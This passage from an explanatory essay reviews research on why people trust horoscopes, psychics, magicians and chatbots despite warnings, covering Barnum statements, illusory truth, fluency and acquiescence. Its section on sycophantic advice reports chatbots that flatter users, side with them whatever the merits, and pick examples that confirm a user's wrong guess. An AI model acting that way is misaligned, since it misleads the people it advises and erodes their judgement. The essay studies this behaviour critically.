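Knowing one's star sign can also change which descriptions seem accurate. *The effect of horoscopes on women's relationships* describes a 1983 study by Fichten and Sunerton, in which people who knew the usual description of their own sign rated it as more accurate for them than the other eleven. It also describes work by Glick and Snyder, who found that people look for events that fit their horoscope and ignore those that do not. Someone who has heard for twenty years that Leos are emotional has had time to collect many examples,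 and a warning at the top of the page would not remove them.

### Predictions from an AI, a horoscope and a personality test

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested whether people treat predictions from AI the same way as predictions from astrology. They analysed answers from 238 online participants, who gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test, and played a game in which they invested 10,000 imaginary dollars over ten rounds. Each participant then read three predictions about their future as an investor, supposedly from an AI model, their star sign and their personality type.

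The predictions had nothing to do with the answers or the game, but the researchers revealed this only at the end. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Participants rated how valid, personal, reliable and useful each prediction seemed, from 1 to 7.

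People who believed the astrological prediction more also tended to believe the AI prediction more. A one-point higher rating for astrology was associated with a 0.31-point higher rating for AI, with the rating for the personality prediction and many other characteristics held constant. The equivalent figure for the personality prediction was 0.46. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition", meaning belief in a scientific technology for reasons that are not very scientific.

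Much of this correlation has a simpler explanation. The three predictions opened differently, with references to the Moon and Saturn, a Myers-Briggs profile or the "digital echo" of the participant's actions, but ended with the same verdict in almost the same words. A participant who thought of herself as a rational investor had a reason to agree with all three, whether or not she believed in astrology. People who tend to give high ratings would also have rated all three highly.

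Other results fit the superstition account better. Participants with stronger paranormal beliefs found the AI prediction more valid, but the effect was modest. A difference of one standard deviation in paranormal belief corresponded to about 0.4 points on the seven-point validity scale. Neither a more analytical thinking style nor familiarity with the sources had a significant effect on perceived validity. But participants rated the astrological prediction 0.66 points less valid than the AI one, and the personality prediction about as valid as the AI one.

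Whether the news was good made a larger difference. Lee's thesis gives the average ratings from the same participants, across all three sources.

| Rating (1 to 7) | Positive prediction | Negative prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personal | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliable | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Useful | 4.34 | 3.61 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people who received bad news mostly did not find it convincing. Participants generally believed the fictitious predictions only when they were flattering, although Lee and colleagues state the finding without that limit. Ratings of the two versions differed most on how personal the predictions seemed, although neither version was personalized.

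The experiment extends the old finding about favourable content to texts with an AI label. It provides little evidence about warnings, because participants believed until the end that the predictions came from their own data. It measured what they thought of the predictions, but not whether they would have invested differently.

### Chatbots and cold reading

Psychics and stage magicians use Barnum statements in *cold reading*, a technique for seeming to know a great deal about a stranger. They start with a statement likely to be true of most people in the audience, watch how the person reacts, follow up on whatever gets a response and drop the rest. Cal State Fullerton's *The Barnum Effect* uses the classroom demonstration to teach students how this works.

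In July 2023 the software engineer Baldur Bjarnason published an essay, "The LLMentalist Effect", which argues that chatbots do the same thing by accident. Marcus, in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, called it a "fantastic analysis". Bjarnason says the people who talk to chatbots most already expect them to be intelligent, just as a psychic's audience is mostly believers. Users think the chatbot's statistically likely replies are specific to them because they supply the connections themselves. The longer they talk to it, the more evidence of intelligence they think they have seen.

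Bjarnason also suggests that warnings can strengthen the illusion. A psychic tells the audience that the spirits are hard to hear, so that listeners blame a wrong guess on a bad connection. Similarly, a notice that a chatbot sometimes "hallucinates" may lead users to treat an error as a lapse by something that normally understands them. This would explain why people dismiss mistakes they have been told to expect. An experimenter could test the idea by showing the same error to people who have and have not seen the notice and comparing how much trust they lose, but Bjarnason argues only by analogy and reports no such experiment.

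*A psychic's con* (2025), a critical reply, objects that the title of Bjarnason's essay primes readers to be sceptical and that some of its opening statements rule out other explanations before the argument begins. Bjarnason does start from the premise that any intelligence in a language model would be "completely unexplained", and concludes that the intelligence must be in the user's mind. That conclusion is hard to maintain when a chatbot's output can be checked independently. For example, a program it writes will run or fail regardless of how the user feels about it, and a psychic faces no equivalent test.

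The analogy is also limited because a cold reader knows almost nothing about the client and has to make general statements sound specific, whereas a chatbot can use whatever the user typed. The man with the cold named his symptoms and his blood-pressure tablets, so the chatbot could give an answer about those tablets. That answer might be wrong, but it wouldn't be a Barnum statement, because it would make no sense to someone who takes no such tablets.

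One way to test whether a reply is generic is to ask whether the man would be just as satisfied with one the chatbot wrote for somebody else. Advice to rest, drink plenty of water and listen to his body would suit most other users too, but an answer about how a decongestant interacts with his tablets would not. Chatbots produce both kinds of advice, often in the same reply. The analogy with cold reading is more convincing for conversations about personality, relationships or the future than for questions with a definite answer.

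Specific details can still mislead. When a chatbot mentions the tablets a user asked about, this shows that it has processed the question, but it doesn't show any knowledge of pharmacology. The closer comparison may be with a psychic whose staff looked up the audience beforehand. In Snyder's horoscope experiment, people rated an identical text more highly after giving their date of birth. Chatbot users often give far more information than that, so if the effect carries over, they may give generic advice too much credit simply because they explained their situation at length first.

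### Sycophantic advice

A chatbot can also please its users through *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Developers can encourage this without meaning to when they train models to give answers that people like. A sycophantic adviser agrees with almost everyone, much as a Barnum statement fits almost everyone, so the person learns very little from either, even though both feel like confirmation.

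Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot whether she was in the right. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she was, and the chatbot sides with her. If it sides with 90 percent of users who are in the right and 20 percent of those in the wrong, her estimate should rise to 82 percent. If it sides with 90 percent of those in the right and 80 percent of those in the wrong, her estimate should rise only to 53 percent, even though the chatbot's reply could be worded the same way in both cases.

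People do not seem to make this adjustment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared how people responded to sycophantic and less sycophantic models when they sought advice about conflicts with others. Participants thought the sycophantic responses were of higher quality, trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more, and became less willing to repair the relationship. Snyder and colleagues had found in 1976 that people thought more highly of an astrologer or psychologist after reading a Barnum description. In both cases, a response that people liked improved their opinion of its source.

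The chatbot can have such an effect without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in the selection of evidence people see. In its mathematical model, a person has a hypothesis, and the chatbot supplies examples that would be typical if that hypothesis were true, instead of examples typical of the real world. Someone who reasons correctly from those examples, but doesn't know how the chatbot chose them, becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

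A small example shows how quickly this can happen. A user tries to guess a rule that picks out certain numbers from 1 to 100. The rule is "even numbers", of which there are 50, but she suspects "multiples of four", of which there are 25. She considers the two equally likely and asks for five examples, with repeats allowed. A sycophantic chatbot gives her only multiples of four. If she assumes that the examples are random, each one is twice as likely under her hypothesis as under the true rule, so her odds become:

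$$\frac{P(\text{multiples of four} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{even numbers} \mid \text{examples})} = \left(\frac{1/25}{1/50}\right)^5 = 32$$

She is now about 97 percent sure of the wrong rule. If the examples had been random even numbers, the chance that all five would be multiples of four would have been 1 in 32. In the other 31 cases, she would have seen at least one number that broke her rule.

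The paper tested this prediction with people who used chatbots to work out a rule about numbers. As far as the researchers could tell, an unmodified GPT chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's hypothesis. People who instead received random sequences that followed the rule saw numbers they did not expect, which helped them discover their mistake.

A general warning to check the chatbot's answers is poorly suited to this problem. Every number the woman saw followed the rule, so she could check all five and find nothing wrong. She needs to know that the chatbot chose them to match her guess. She could then ignore the examples or ask for some that might prove her guess wrong.

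*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment that gave people information of this kind. Participants talked to a sycophantic AI about a conflict with someone in their lives. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three: a statement that they were talking to an AI, a warning that the AI was sycophantic, or the same warning with a description of how sycophancy can harm relationships and well-being. The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The sycophancy warnings changed how people saw the AI and reduced their dependence on it, but no label meaningfully increased their willingness to repair the relationship or reduced their certainty that they were right.

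This study gives much better evidence about warnings than the old experiments with invalid and satirical tests, because it measured people's opinion of the source separately from how much its advice influenced them. Participants who had learned to see the AI as a flatterer were about as convinced by its flattery as those who had not.

This may be because people usually enter such a conversation with a view of who was at fault, and a warning about the AI gives them no new reason to change it. The AI has only restated their side of the quarrel more articulately. Even if they understand from the warning that it would have supported them anyway, they still don't know what the other person would have said.

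## Accepting what one has been told is a trick

People can disregard a warning by not fully believing it, or by believing it and still acting as if it were false. A poster outside a magic show says that the magician uses tricks, but a woman leaves the show thinking that he might really have read someone's mind. Her husband believes the poster, yet he refuses to hand over a photograph of their daughter when the magician offers to stick a pin through it. A better explanation of the tricks might change the woman's mind, but her husband already accepts that they are tricks.

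The woman resembles the participants who recognised that a sycophantic AI was flattering them but stayed just as sure that they were right about their quarrel. Most of the research on people like her comes from psychologists who had magicians perform for students.

### Magicians in the classroom

*Occult Belief* (Benassi, Singer and Reynolds, 1980) describes how a magician performed ordinary tricks for university classes. Some students were told beforehand that he was a psychic, and others that he was a conjuror. The researchers then scored the students' written reactions. Students told he was a psychic gave more psychic explanations, but *Magic Performances* (Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than half of each group, including the one told he was a conjuror, considered a psychic explanation.

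The exact proportion is uncertain. *Conjuring cognition* (Wiseman and Watt, 2020), a review of teaching with magic tricks, describes what appears to be the same experiment but reports that about a third of the students who expected a magician decided he was psychic. The difference may come from how people read the students' comments. A student who writes that the man was either psychic or very good at tricks has considered a psychic explanation without settling on it.

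Lesaffre and colleagues replaced the comments with ratings. They ran three studies with psychology students at Goldsmiths in London and analysed the answers of 261. In the first study, a professional magician did about 20 minutes of fairly conventional tricks, such as finding chosen cards and appearing to move a key with his mind. The students weren't very impressed, so for the other two studies the researchers staged something closer to a séance. A different magician guessed which colours five volunteers had picked on a die, and deliberately got two wrong to seem more believable. He then pretended to contact the dead father (in the last study, the grandmother) of a woman in the audience who was working with the researchers. He got most details right and some nearly right, such as Zack for Jack, and the woman became more and more upset.

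Before each performance, students read a booklet. Half of the booklets, distributed at random, described the performer as a professional magician who would show his "conjuring deception skills", and the other half described him as a professional psychic. Afterwards, students rated their agreement with three explanations from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 meaning uncertain. Across both groups, the average rating was 3.82 for psychic powers, 4.06 for ordinary trickery and 1.95 for a religious miracle.

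The label made no significant difference to these ratings. It may still have had a small effect, because with this many students and such varied answers, a gap of less than about half a point would probably have gone undetected. The performance mattered more, with psychic ratings about 1.1 points higher for the séance than for the conventional tricks.

With an average of 3.82, the audience was uncertain rather than convinced. Of the 261 students, 96 agreed with two explanations at once, rating both psychic powers and trickery above 4. They may have thought that the performer mixed real powers with tricks, or they may not have distinguished between the two ideas. Lesaffre and colleagues found signs in the answers that some students confused the words "psychic" and "conjuring".

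### What the students heard first

These studies are weaker evidence than they seem that people believe in spite of a label, because the students had also heard a statement that contradicted the label. Before anyone opened a booklet, an experimenter told the whole class that the university's researchers had tested many supposed psychics and that most had failed, but that Jon, the performer, had passed eight of ten preliminary tests, significantly better than chance. Half of the students then read that Jon was a magician and that "to the best of our knowledge" he would use no real psychic skills. The booklet didn't withdraw the test results, so a student in this group who gave psychic powers a 5 may have believed the experimenter.

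The speech can't be the whole explanation, though, because students in an earlier experiment heard nearly the same speech and the label did affect them. *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation* (Mohr, Koutrakis and Kuhn, 2015) describes how 91 students watched a magician place lit candles on six face-down pieces of paper, each with a name on it. One name was a dead person's. A volunteer blew the candles out, and about 20 seconds later the one on the dead person's name relit itself.

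| What the booklet called the performer | Average rating for psychic powers | Average rating for trickery |
|---|---|---|
| A psychic | 2.82 | 5.02 |
| A magician | 2.11 | 5.89 |

Both differences were significant. Ratings for psychic powers were low in both groups, so most students seem to have recognised a trick even when they had read in the booklet that it was genuine.

The wording of the booklets may explain why the label worked in 2015. That year's booklet described the performer as "not a real psychic", which directly contradicted the speech. For the 2018 studies, the researchers rewrote the two descriptions to match in length and structure, and they suspect this blurred the difference. The séance was also more persuasive than the candles. But the label had no detectable effect on the conventional tricks in the first 2018 study either. That study had only 49 students, however, so it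 could easily have missed an effect.

A later experiment helps distinguish between these possibilities. *Experiencing misinformation* (Kuhn, Ortega and colleagues, 2022) combined the persuasive séance with the blunter wording. All 225 participants, who were sixth-form students at a university open day, heard the speech about the psychic tests. One group, added for this experiment, then read nothing about the performer. A second read that he was "not a real psychic but a professional magician". The third read the same statement and was also told that he used accomplices in the audience, an electronic die, and cold reading, which relies on the Barnum effect.

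| What students read | Psychic rating, compared with no label | Trickery rating, compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| He is a magician | about 0.5 lower (not significant) | about 1.0 higher |
| He is a magician, and these are his methods | about 1.2 lower | about 1.0 higher |

Telling students that the performer was a magician made them more willing to accept trickery as an explanation, but it did not clearly make them give up the psychic one. Only the group that knew his methods rated psychic powers significantly lower than the group given no label. The evidence that explaining the methods works better than the label alone is weaker, because the difference between those two groups was not quite significant. In a second experiment with 125 students, explaining the methods again lowered psychic ratings compared with no label, by about 0.8 points.

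Kuhn and colleagues also measured students' general belief in psychic powers before and after the show. This belief rose in the group with no label and did not change significantly in the group that knew the methods. Among students who knew only that the performer was a magician, it rose by a little under 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. In their abstract, the researchers describe this as an increase despite the warning, but the result narrowly missed significance.

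Students may hold on to the psychic explanation because being told that the performer is a magician doesn't explain what they saw. Suppose a student gives psychic powers a 5 percent chance before the show. She thinks a real psychic would come as close as "Zack" half of the time. She can't think of a trick that would do it, so she gives a magician only a 5 percent chance of coming that close. When the performer says "Zack", the odds for psychic powers are multiplied by ten, from 1:19 to 10:19, and the probability rises to 34 percent. If she instead knows that the upset woman is an accomplice, she expects a magician to succeed every time, so the same guess halves the original odds and the probability falls to under 3 percent. The difference comes from knowing a trick that fits, since she accepts in both cases that magicians use tricks.

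A persuasive performance can have this effect even when the performer isn't introduced as a psychic. In *Talking to the dead in the classroom*, Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues (2020) repeated the séance with 419 Swiss students and left it ambiguous who the performer was. Sixty-five percent reported witnessing a genuine paranormal event.

People may also accept a false explanation because it sounds scientific. In *Fake science*, Lan, Mohr and colleagues had a magician guess which hand a lecturer was hiding a coin in, supposedly by reading her tiny facial expressions and muscle movements. He used a concealed device to guess correctly all four times. The 90 students, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, favoured psychological skill over trickery as the explanation, whether they had read that he belonged to a magic association or a psychology association. They also became more convinced that such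 skills can be used to read people's thoughts in other situations. This was a weak test of a warning, because the labels differed by only one word and a member of a magic association could still be able to read faces.

Even the weakest of these magician labels, which Kuhn and colleagues call a "general warning", told students that nothing in the show was psychic, whereas ChatGPT's notice warns only that some answers may be wrong. The notice would therefore probably do even less to change how people see a particular answer. Like the bare word "magician", it also doesn't explain how the effect is produced. A user who knows that chatbots make mistakes may have no idea how a program that doesn't have the answer could write such an informed paragraph about blood-pressure tablets. Similarly, videos labelled as deepfakes can influence some viewers even when they accept the label.

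### ELIZA

The best-known case of this kind in computing is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described in 1966. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's words into questions. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, matched the surrounding words to a template, swapped words such as "you" and "me", and inserted the result into a stock phrase. If someone typed that ELIZA seemed to hate them, it could copy the word "hate" into a question about why they thought so, although it contained no information about what hatred is. When it found no keyword, it asked the user to go on or returned to an earlier remark.

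In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalls that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he proposed to record people's conversations with ELIZA, they accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His 1966 paper also mentions people who were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but they don't show that someone can accept a label and still believe, because they hadn't accepted it.

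Weizenbaum observed that people confided in the program and wanted privacy, and he interpreted this as delusion. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, which doesn't suggest that they think the diary understands them. The secretary may have believed that ELIZA understood her, or she may not have wanted her employer to read what she typed. Weizenbaum told the story ten years after his paper on the program, and he did not count how many people reacted this way or ask them what they believed. The anecdote also doesn't show that anyone relied on ELIZA, because the program gave no advice.

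In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 adults in the United States and found that about two-thirds did not completely rule out that ChatGPT has subjective experiences. People who used it more tended to attribute more experience to it. This resembles Weizenbaum's story, since nearly all the respondents presumably knew that ChatGPT is a computer program. However, declining to rule something out is much weaker than believing it, and many philosophers would also decline to rule this out.

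*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined whether people who hold such beliefs are more likely to follow a chatbot's advice. The study's 410 participants said which mental capacities they thought a language model has, then made decisions that they could revise after seeing its advice. People who thought the model was more intelligent (better at things like reasoning and planning) took its advice more often. People who thought it was more conscious did not take its advice more often, and those who attributed more feelings and experiences to it took its advice somewhat less. The researchers did not change what anyone believed, so something else, such as familiarity with AI, could explain these correlations. But they fit the earlier finding that a chatbot's competence affects trust much more than its warmth.

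This makes ELIZA a less useful comparison for the man with the cold than it may seem. He can be sure that ChatGPT has no feelings and still think it knows a lot about medicines. If so, reminding him that he is talking to a machine would address a mistake he hasn't made. This may also be why the plain AI label in the sycophancy experiment had no detectable effect.

### Acquiescence

The people discussed so far still believed to some extent in the discredited source they followed, but the husband who keeps the photograph in his wallet does not. In *Believing What We Do Not Believe* (2016), the psychologist Jane Risen explains behaviour like his as *acquiescence*, which means recognising that an intuition is mistaken and acting on it anyway.

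Risen's account starts from a common theory that divides thinking into two processes. System 1 quickly produces intuitive answers, and System 2 is slower and can check them. In Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's version, a wrong intuition survives when System 2 fails to catch it, perhaps because the person is distracted or doesn't know the relevant rule. The theory tends to assume that someone who notices an error will also correct it.

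Risen separates detecting an error from correcting it. For example, a driver mentions that she has never had an accident and immediately feels that she has tempted fate. She detects the error in this intuition when she reflects that a remark can't cause a crash. On the standard account, she should then correct the intuition and carry on with the conversation, but on Risen's account she may leave it uncorrected and touch wood, while agreeing that doing so makes no difference. This explains why superstitions are common among intelligent and educated adults, who can easily see what is wrong with such beliefs.

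The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when the error is explained. If people follow bad intuitions only because they haven't noticed the error, then pointing it out should stop them. If some people acquiesce, they will follow the intuition even after showing that they understand the error.

Walco and Risen (2016), in *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*, tested this with trays of marbles, among other tasks. Participants choose a tray and win by drawing a red marble from it. Tray A holds 10 red and 90 white marbles, a 10 percent chance of winning. Tray B holds 1 red and 8 white, an 11 percent chance. Tray B has better odds, but many people feel drawn to Tray A, which has more red marbles. For a control group, Tray A held 1 red and 9 white marbles, so its odds were still 10 percent but it had no more red marbles than Tray B. If more people choose Tray A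 when it has ten red marbles than when it has one, the number of red marbles must be attracting them, because carelessness or indifference would affect both groups.

A choice counted as acquiescence if the person had the faulty intuition, acknowledged that it was irrational, and followed it anyway. Bownds (2017), summarising this research in *When intuition overrides reason*, reports that between a third and a half of people went with their gut feeling after showing that they understood which choice was more likely to pay off. Walco and Risen found the same kind of behaviour in a game of exchanging lottery envelopes, in blackjack and in a football coaching decision.

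In the marble experiment, Tray B wins only one more time in every 90 draws than Tray A, so if the prize were £9, choosing Tray A would cost an average of 10p. Someone who enjoys drawing from a tray with ten winners might consider that a fair price, which makes it hard to call the choice an error. The results show that understanding the odds isn't always enough to change what people do, but they don't show how many people would act against their own judgement if it could seriously harm them.

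In *Rationally Irrational*, Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023) argue that people who detect an error in their reasoning then decide whether to correct it, based on what they expect to gain and how much effort it will take. In *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, Walco suggests that people are more likely to give in to an intuition when ignoring it seems riskier than ignoring the odds, and when they can find a reason why the general rule doesn't apply to their case.

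The man with the cold could easily find such a reason. He knows that chatbots make mistakes, but he could assume that they make them on harder questions than his, which is an ordinary one about two common medicines. If he thought the answer was reliable enough to act on, he followed his own judgement, which may have been poor. He acquiesced only if he thought he ought to ask the pharmacist and took the tablet anyway. An observer would see him take the tablet in both cases and couldn't tell which had happened.

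Acquiescence requires knowing that a particular choice is wrong, and a general warning rarely gives people that knowledge. Walco and Risen's participants knew that the tray they were choosing was the worse one. A user learns from the notice only that some answers are wrong, so he can accept it fully and still think that this answer is right. But he can know that he ought to check, so acquiescence better explains why people skip a check they believe they should make than why they believe a wrong answer. The student who used AI "way more than I probably should" comes close to describing this, because she admitted that she didn't keep to her own standard. If this is what happens, repeating the warning would not help much, since she already agreed with it. Making the check quicker might help more, because she probably skipped it to avoid the effort.

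### Surveys of people who distrust AI and use it

Surveys often find that people who don't trust AI use it anyway, which can look like acquiescence on a large scale. In the 2025 Developer Survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84 percent of respondents used AI tools in their work or planned to. Only 33 percent trusted the accuracy of the output, and 46 percent distrusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 percent (46 + 84 − 100) both distrusted the tools and used them or planned to. The Gallup survey on health information shows the overlap more directly, since the roughly one-third who distrusted the information had all recently used AI to get it.

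These figures show that people who distrust AI still use it, but not that anyone acted against their better judgement. Suppose three programmers tell a survey that they distrust AI and use it every day. Dana asks it for code, then reads every line and runs her tests before accepting it. Emil uses it only to name variables and write throwaway scripts, so its mistakes do little harm. Farah pastes its code into a payment system without testing it, although she thinks she should test it. All three give the same two answers, but only Farah is acquiescing. Distrust leads Dana to check the code and Emil to limit what he asks for.

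The developers' survey offers some evidence that many respondents are not like Farah. When asked why they would still turn to another person in a future with advanced AI, 75 percent chose "when I don't trust AI's answers". These respondents expect to look elsewhere when they distrust an answer, although they may not do so at the end of a long day.

In the same way, a patient who distrusts a chatbot may use it only to prepare questions for a doctor. Or she may have started to distrust it after it gave her a bad answer, too late to affect how she used it. The global survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG came closer to measuring the problem, because it asked employees about relying on AI output without evaluating it. But that question doesn't identify acquiescence either, because an employee who lets a chatbot suggest a title for a team lunch has no reason to evaluate the suggestion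 and may not think she should have.

To find people like Farah, researchers would have to ask respondents about the last time they acted on an AI's answer. They would need to know whether the respondent thought at the time that she should check the answer, whether she did, and what would have happened if it had been wrong. A respondent who says she thought she should check a dose of medicine but didn't meets Risen's conditions. Low trust and daily use aren't enough to show whether someone meets them.

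## Fluent, repeated and confident wording

People can only act against their better judgement if they doubt an answer, and a well-written answer may not raise any doubt. The reply to the man with the cold was easy to read, sounded sure and gave reasons. Each of these qualities can make a claim more believable without making it more likely to be true. A chatbot's answers usually have all three, which makes it hard to tell what persuades the reader.

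### Why easy reading feels like truth

*Processing fluency* is how easy something feels to read or understand, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. Calio, Musch and Nadarevic describe a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people were more likely to judge a statement true when the colour contrast made it easy to read. In *Only Half of What I’ll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) list similar effects for print fonts, speakers' accents, the sound quality of a recording, and how easily people can pronounce the source's name.

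Colour and sound quality have nothing to do with truth, but fluency is often a useful cue to it. Jalbert and colleagues explain that people judge a claim by asking whether it fits their other beliefs, whether it is consistent, whether the source is credible, whether others believe it and whether there is evidence for it. A claim that does well on these questions also tends to be easier to process, so ease of reading gives people a quick estimate of what a careful check would find. But people notice the ease more than its cause, so they can mistake the effect of a clear font for a sign that the claim is sound.

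Repetition can also be a useful cue. Suppose a tourist asks ten strangers when a museum closes. Six know and say five o'clock, while the other four guess and each name a different wrong hour. Only the true answer comes up more than once, because there are many wrong hours to guess. The tourist would do well to believe the answer she hears most often, unless most of the strangers had read the same outdated guidebook. She would also go wrong if she counted one stranger's repeated answer several times. Similarly, when a chatbot makes the same claim in its opening, explanation and summary, the claim still comes from only one source.

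Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, found that how much fluency influences people's judgements of truth depends on whether relying on it has worked before. Someone who has read many smooth and correct chatbot answers may therefore have learned to rely on smoothness. But if a chatbot's wrong answers are as smooth as its right ones, smoothness can't help her tell them apart, for the same reason that a notice on every answer can't.

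### The illusory truth effect

In a typical experiment, people read a list of trivia statements, some of them false. Minutes or days later, they judge a second list that mixes those statements with new ones, and they rate the repeated statements as truer than the new ones. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported this *illusory truth effect* in 1977. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, cited by Jalbert and colleagues, pooled 70 estimates and found an average effect of half a standard deviation. Part of the effect comes from fluency, since people process repeated statements more easily, and part comes from remembering where they saw them.

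In 1992, Begg, Anas and Farinacci told participants which sources were untruthful. Participants rated repeated statements from these sources as less true than repeated statements from truthful sources, but still as truer than statements they had never seen.

Henkel and Mattson's *Reading is believing* (2011) reports a similar pattern in five experiments. Undergraduates read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source. They judged statements they had read several times to be more valid than those they had read once or not at all, whichever source the statements came from. This happened whether they learned that a source was unreliable before or after reading, and even when they remembered little about the statements or their sources. Henkel and Mattson suggest that a statement can feel familiar, and therefore true, when people have no cue to remind them where it came from. If so,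 an on-screen notice that a chatbot is unreliable may do little for someone who reads its claim about a sleep supplement in March and finds the claim familiar in June.

In *Experiential fluency and declarative advice jointly inform judgments of truth*, Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018) report four experiments in which participants judged whether statements were true while advice on the answer, labelled as highly valid, stayed visible. Fluency still influenced their judgements. Its effect added to that of the advice, so fluency raised a statement's credibility by about as much when the advice opposed the statement as when it supported it.

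The illusory truth effect also persists when people are paid for correct answers, according to research by Speckmann and Unkelbach that Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite. In a follow-up experiment that combined payment with advice, researchers told 200 people in Germany that half of the statements they were about to read were false. The participants then judged statements they had already read and new ones, each shown with the opinion of one of two advisers. The researchers told them that one adviser was always right and the other was right half of the time, no better than chance. Half of the participants won ten cents for each correct judgement and lost ten for each wrong one.

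When the perfect adviser called a statement false, participants still judged it true 25 percent of the time if they had seen it before, compared with 21 percent if it was new. Payment made no detectable difference to this gap. The advice itself had a much larger effect. Participants judged statements true 88 percent of the time when the perfect adviser called them true, and 23 percent when it called them false. They often contradicted the adviser even though it was never wrong, so some of them may not have believed the description or paid attention to it.

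In another experiment from the same series, participants saw advice only if they requested it, and the advice was always right. They requested it for 52 percent of new statements and 47 percent of repeated ones. Once they had it, they almost always followed it, and repetition no longer made a difference. Repetition misled them partly by making them less likely to check. A chatbot user could be misled in the same way if they don't look up a claim because it sounds familiar.

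### Warnings against illusory truth

Jalbert and colleagues noticed that most experiments on repetition already contained a kind of warning, because the researchers either told participants that some statements were false or asked them to judge each statement on first reading. To find out what happens without such a warning, the team had people read 36 trivia claims, half of them false, and later rate those claims together with 36 new ones. The team warned some participants about false claims before the first reading, others only before the rating, and the rest not at all.

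| Experiment | New claims rated true | Repeated claims rated true: no warning | Warning only before rating | Warning before reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 students, rating after 3 to 6 days | 51% | 70% | not tested | 60% |
| 282 online workers, after 20 minutes | 46–53% | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| 404 online workers, after 20 minutes | 49–50% | not tested | 76% | 61% |

In the two online experiments, people who received the early warning saw it again before the rating. Across all three experiments, repetition raised truth ratings by 1.42 standard deviations without a warning and by 0.68 with an early one. A warning given only before the rating did not reduce the effect.

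In the third experiment, one group read that "some" of the claims were false and another read that "half" were. The two warnings worked equally well. Error rates may still matter, since the experiment tested only one rate and people may have taken "some" to mean about half.

The warnings lowered belief in true and false claims by about the same amount, so people got no better at telling them apart. This was an improvement in the experiment, where people believed too many of the repeated claims, half of which were false. But if a chatbot is right nine times in ten, a warning that lowered belief equally in everything it writes would mostly make people doubt true statements.

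Jalbert and colleagues think the timing of a warning matters because people normally assume that what others tell them is true. A student warned before reading the claims may see that biking is the first event in a triathlon and wonder whether it is really swimming. Days later, she may think of swimming again and be less sure of the claim. If she is warned only before rating the claim, she has already read it without considering an alternative. The warning also tells her little at that point, because being asked to rate claims as true or false already implies that some are false.

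The results suggest that the early warning did not just make people more cautious, since caution would have lowered their ratings of new claims too, and those ratings did not fall. But the experiments did not record what people thought while they read, so they don't show directly that people considered alternatives.

Jalbert and colleagues found that an early warning reduced the effect of repetition on belief by more than half but did not remove it. Their results therefore need not conflict with those of Henkel and Mattson, who found the effect whether the discrediting came before or after reading.

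A late warning may help if people understand it well enough. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, told participants about the illusory truth effect and asked them to prevent it. In the first experiment, they advised participants to consider whether they had already seen a statement, but this did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they added reminders and questions to check that participants had understood the warning, and the effect became smaller but did not disappear.

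The surrounding text also affects whether people believe a statement. In *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) confirmed that warning people that half of the statements were false lowered their ratings of repeated statements only. With or without a warning, people found unfamiliar statements more credible when they appeared among obviously true statements than among obviously false ones. This could help a chatbot's errors pass unnoticed, since a wrong sentence about a drug interaction may appear in a paragraph of correct, familiar facts about colds.

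ChatGPT's notice is visible before the user reads an answer, which these experiments suggest is the right time for a warning. But the participants had just learned that some of the claims were false, whereas the man with the cold had read the notice many times. The experiments also measured belief in trivia, so they don't show whether a warning would have changed what he did.

### Confidence and length

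Fluency and confidence are separate qualities of wording. "I have no idea" is easy to read but expresses no confidence, while the terms of a contract can be completely definite in sentences that few people can follow. Length is separate from both, since a long answer can be easy or hard to read, and confident or tentative.

People tend to believe advisers who sound sure, a habit known as the *confidence heuristic*. It often works between people. Someone who knows the way to the station will usually give directions without hesitation, and someone who confidently gives wrong directions may lose other people's trust. Confidence can be a much weaker sign of accuracy in a chatbot, whose false statements can sound as sure as its true ones.

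Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well a model's answers convey its uncertainty to readers. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's internal confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Users normally see the text of an answer without these probabilities.

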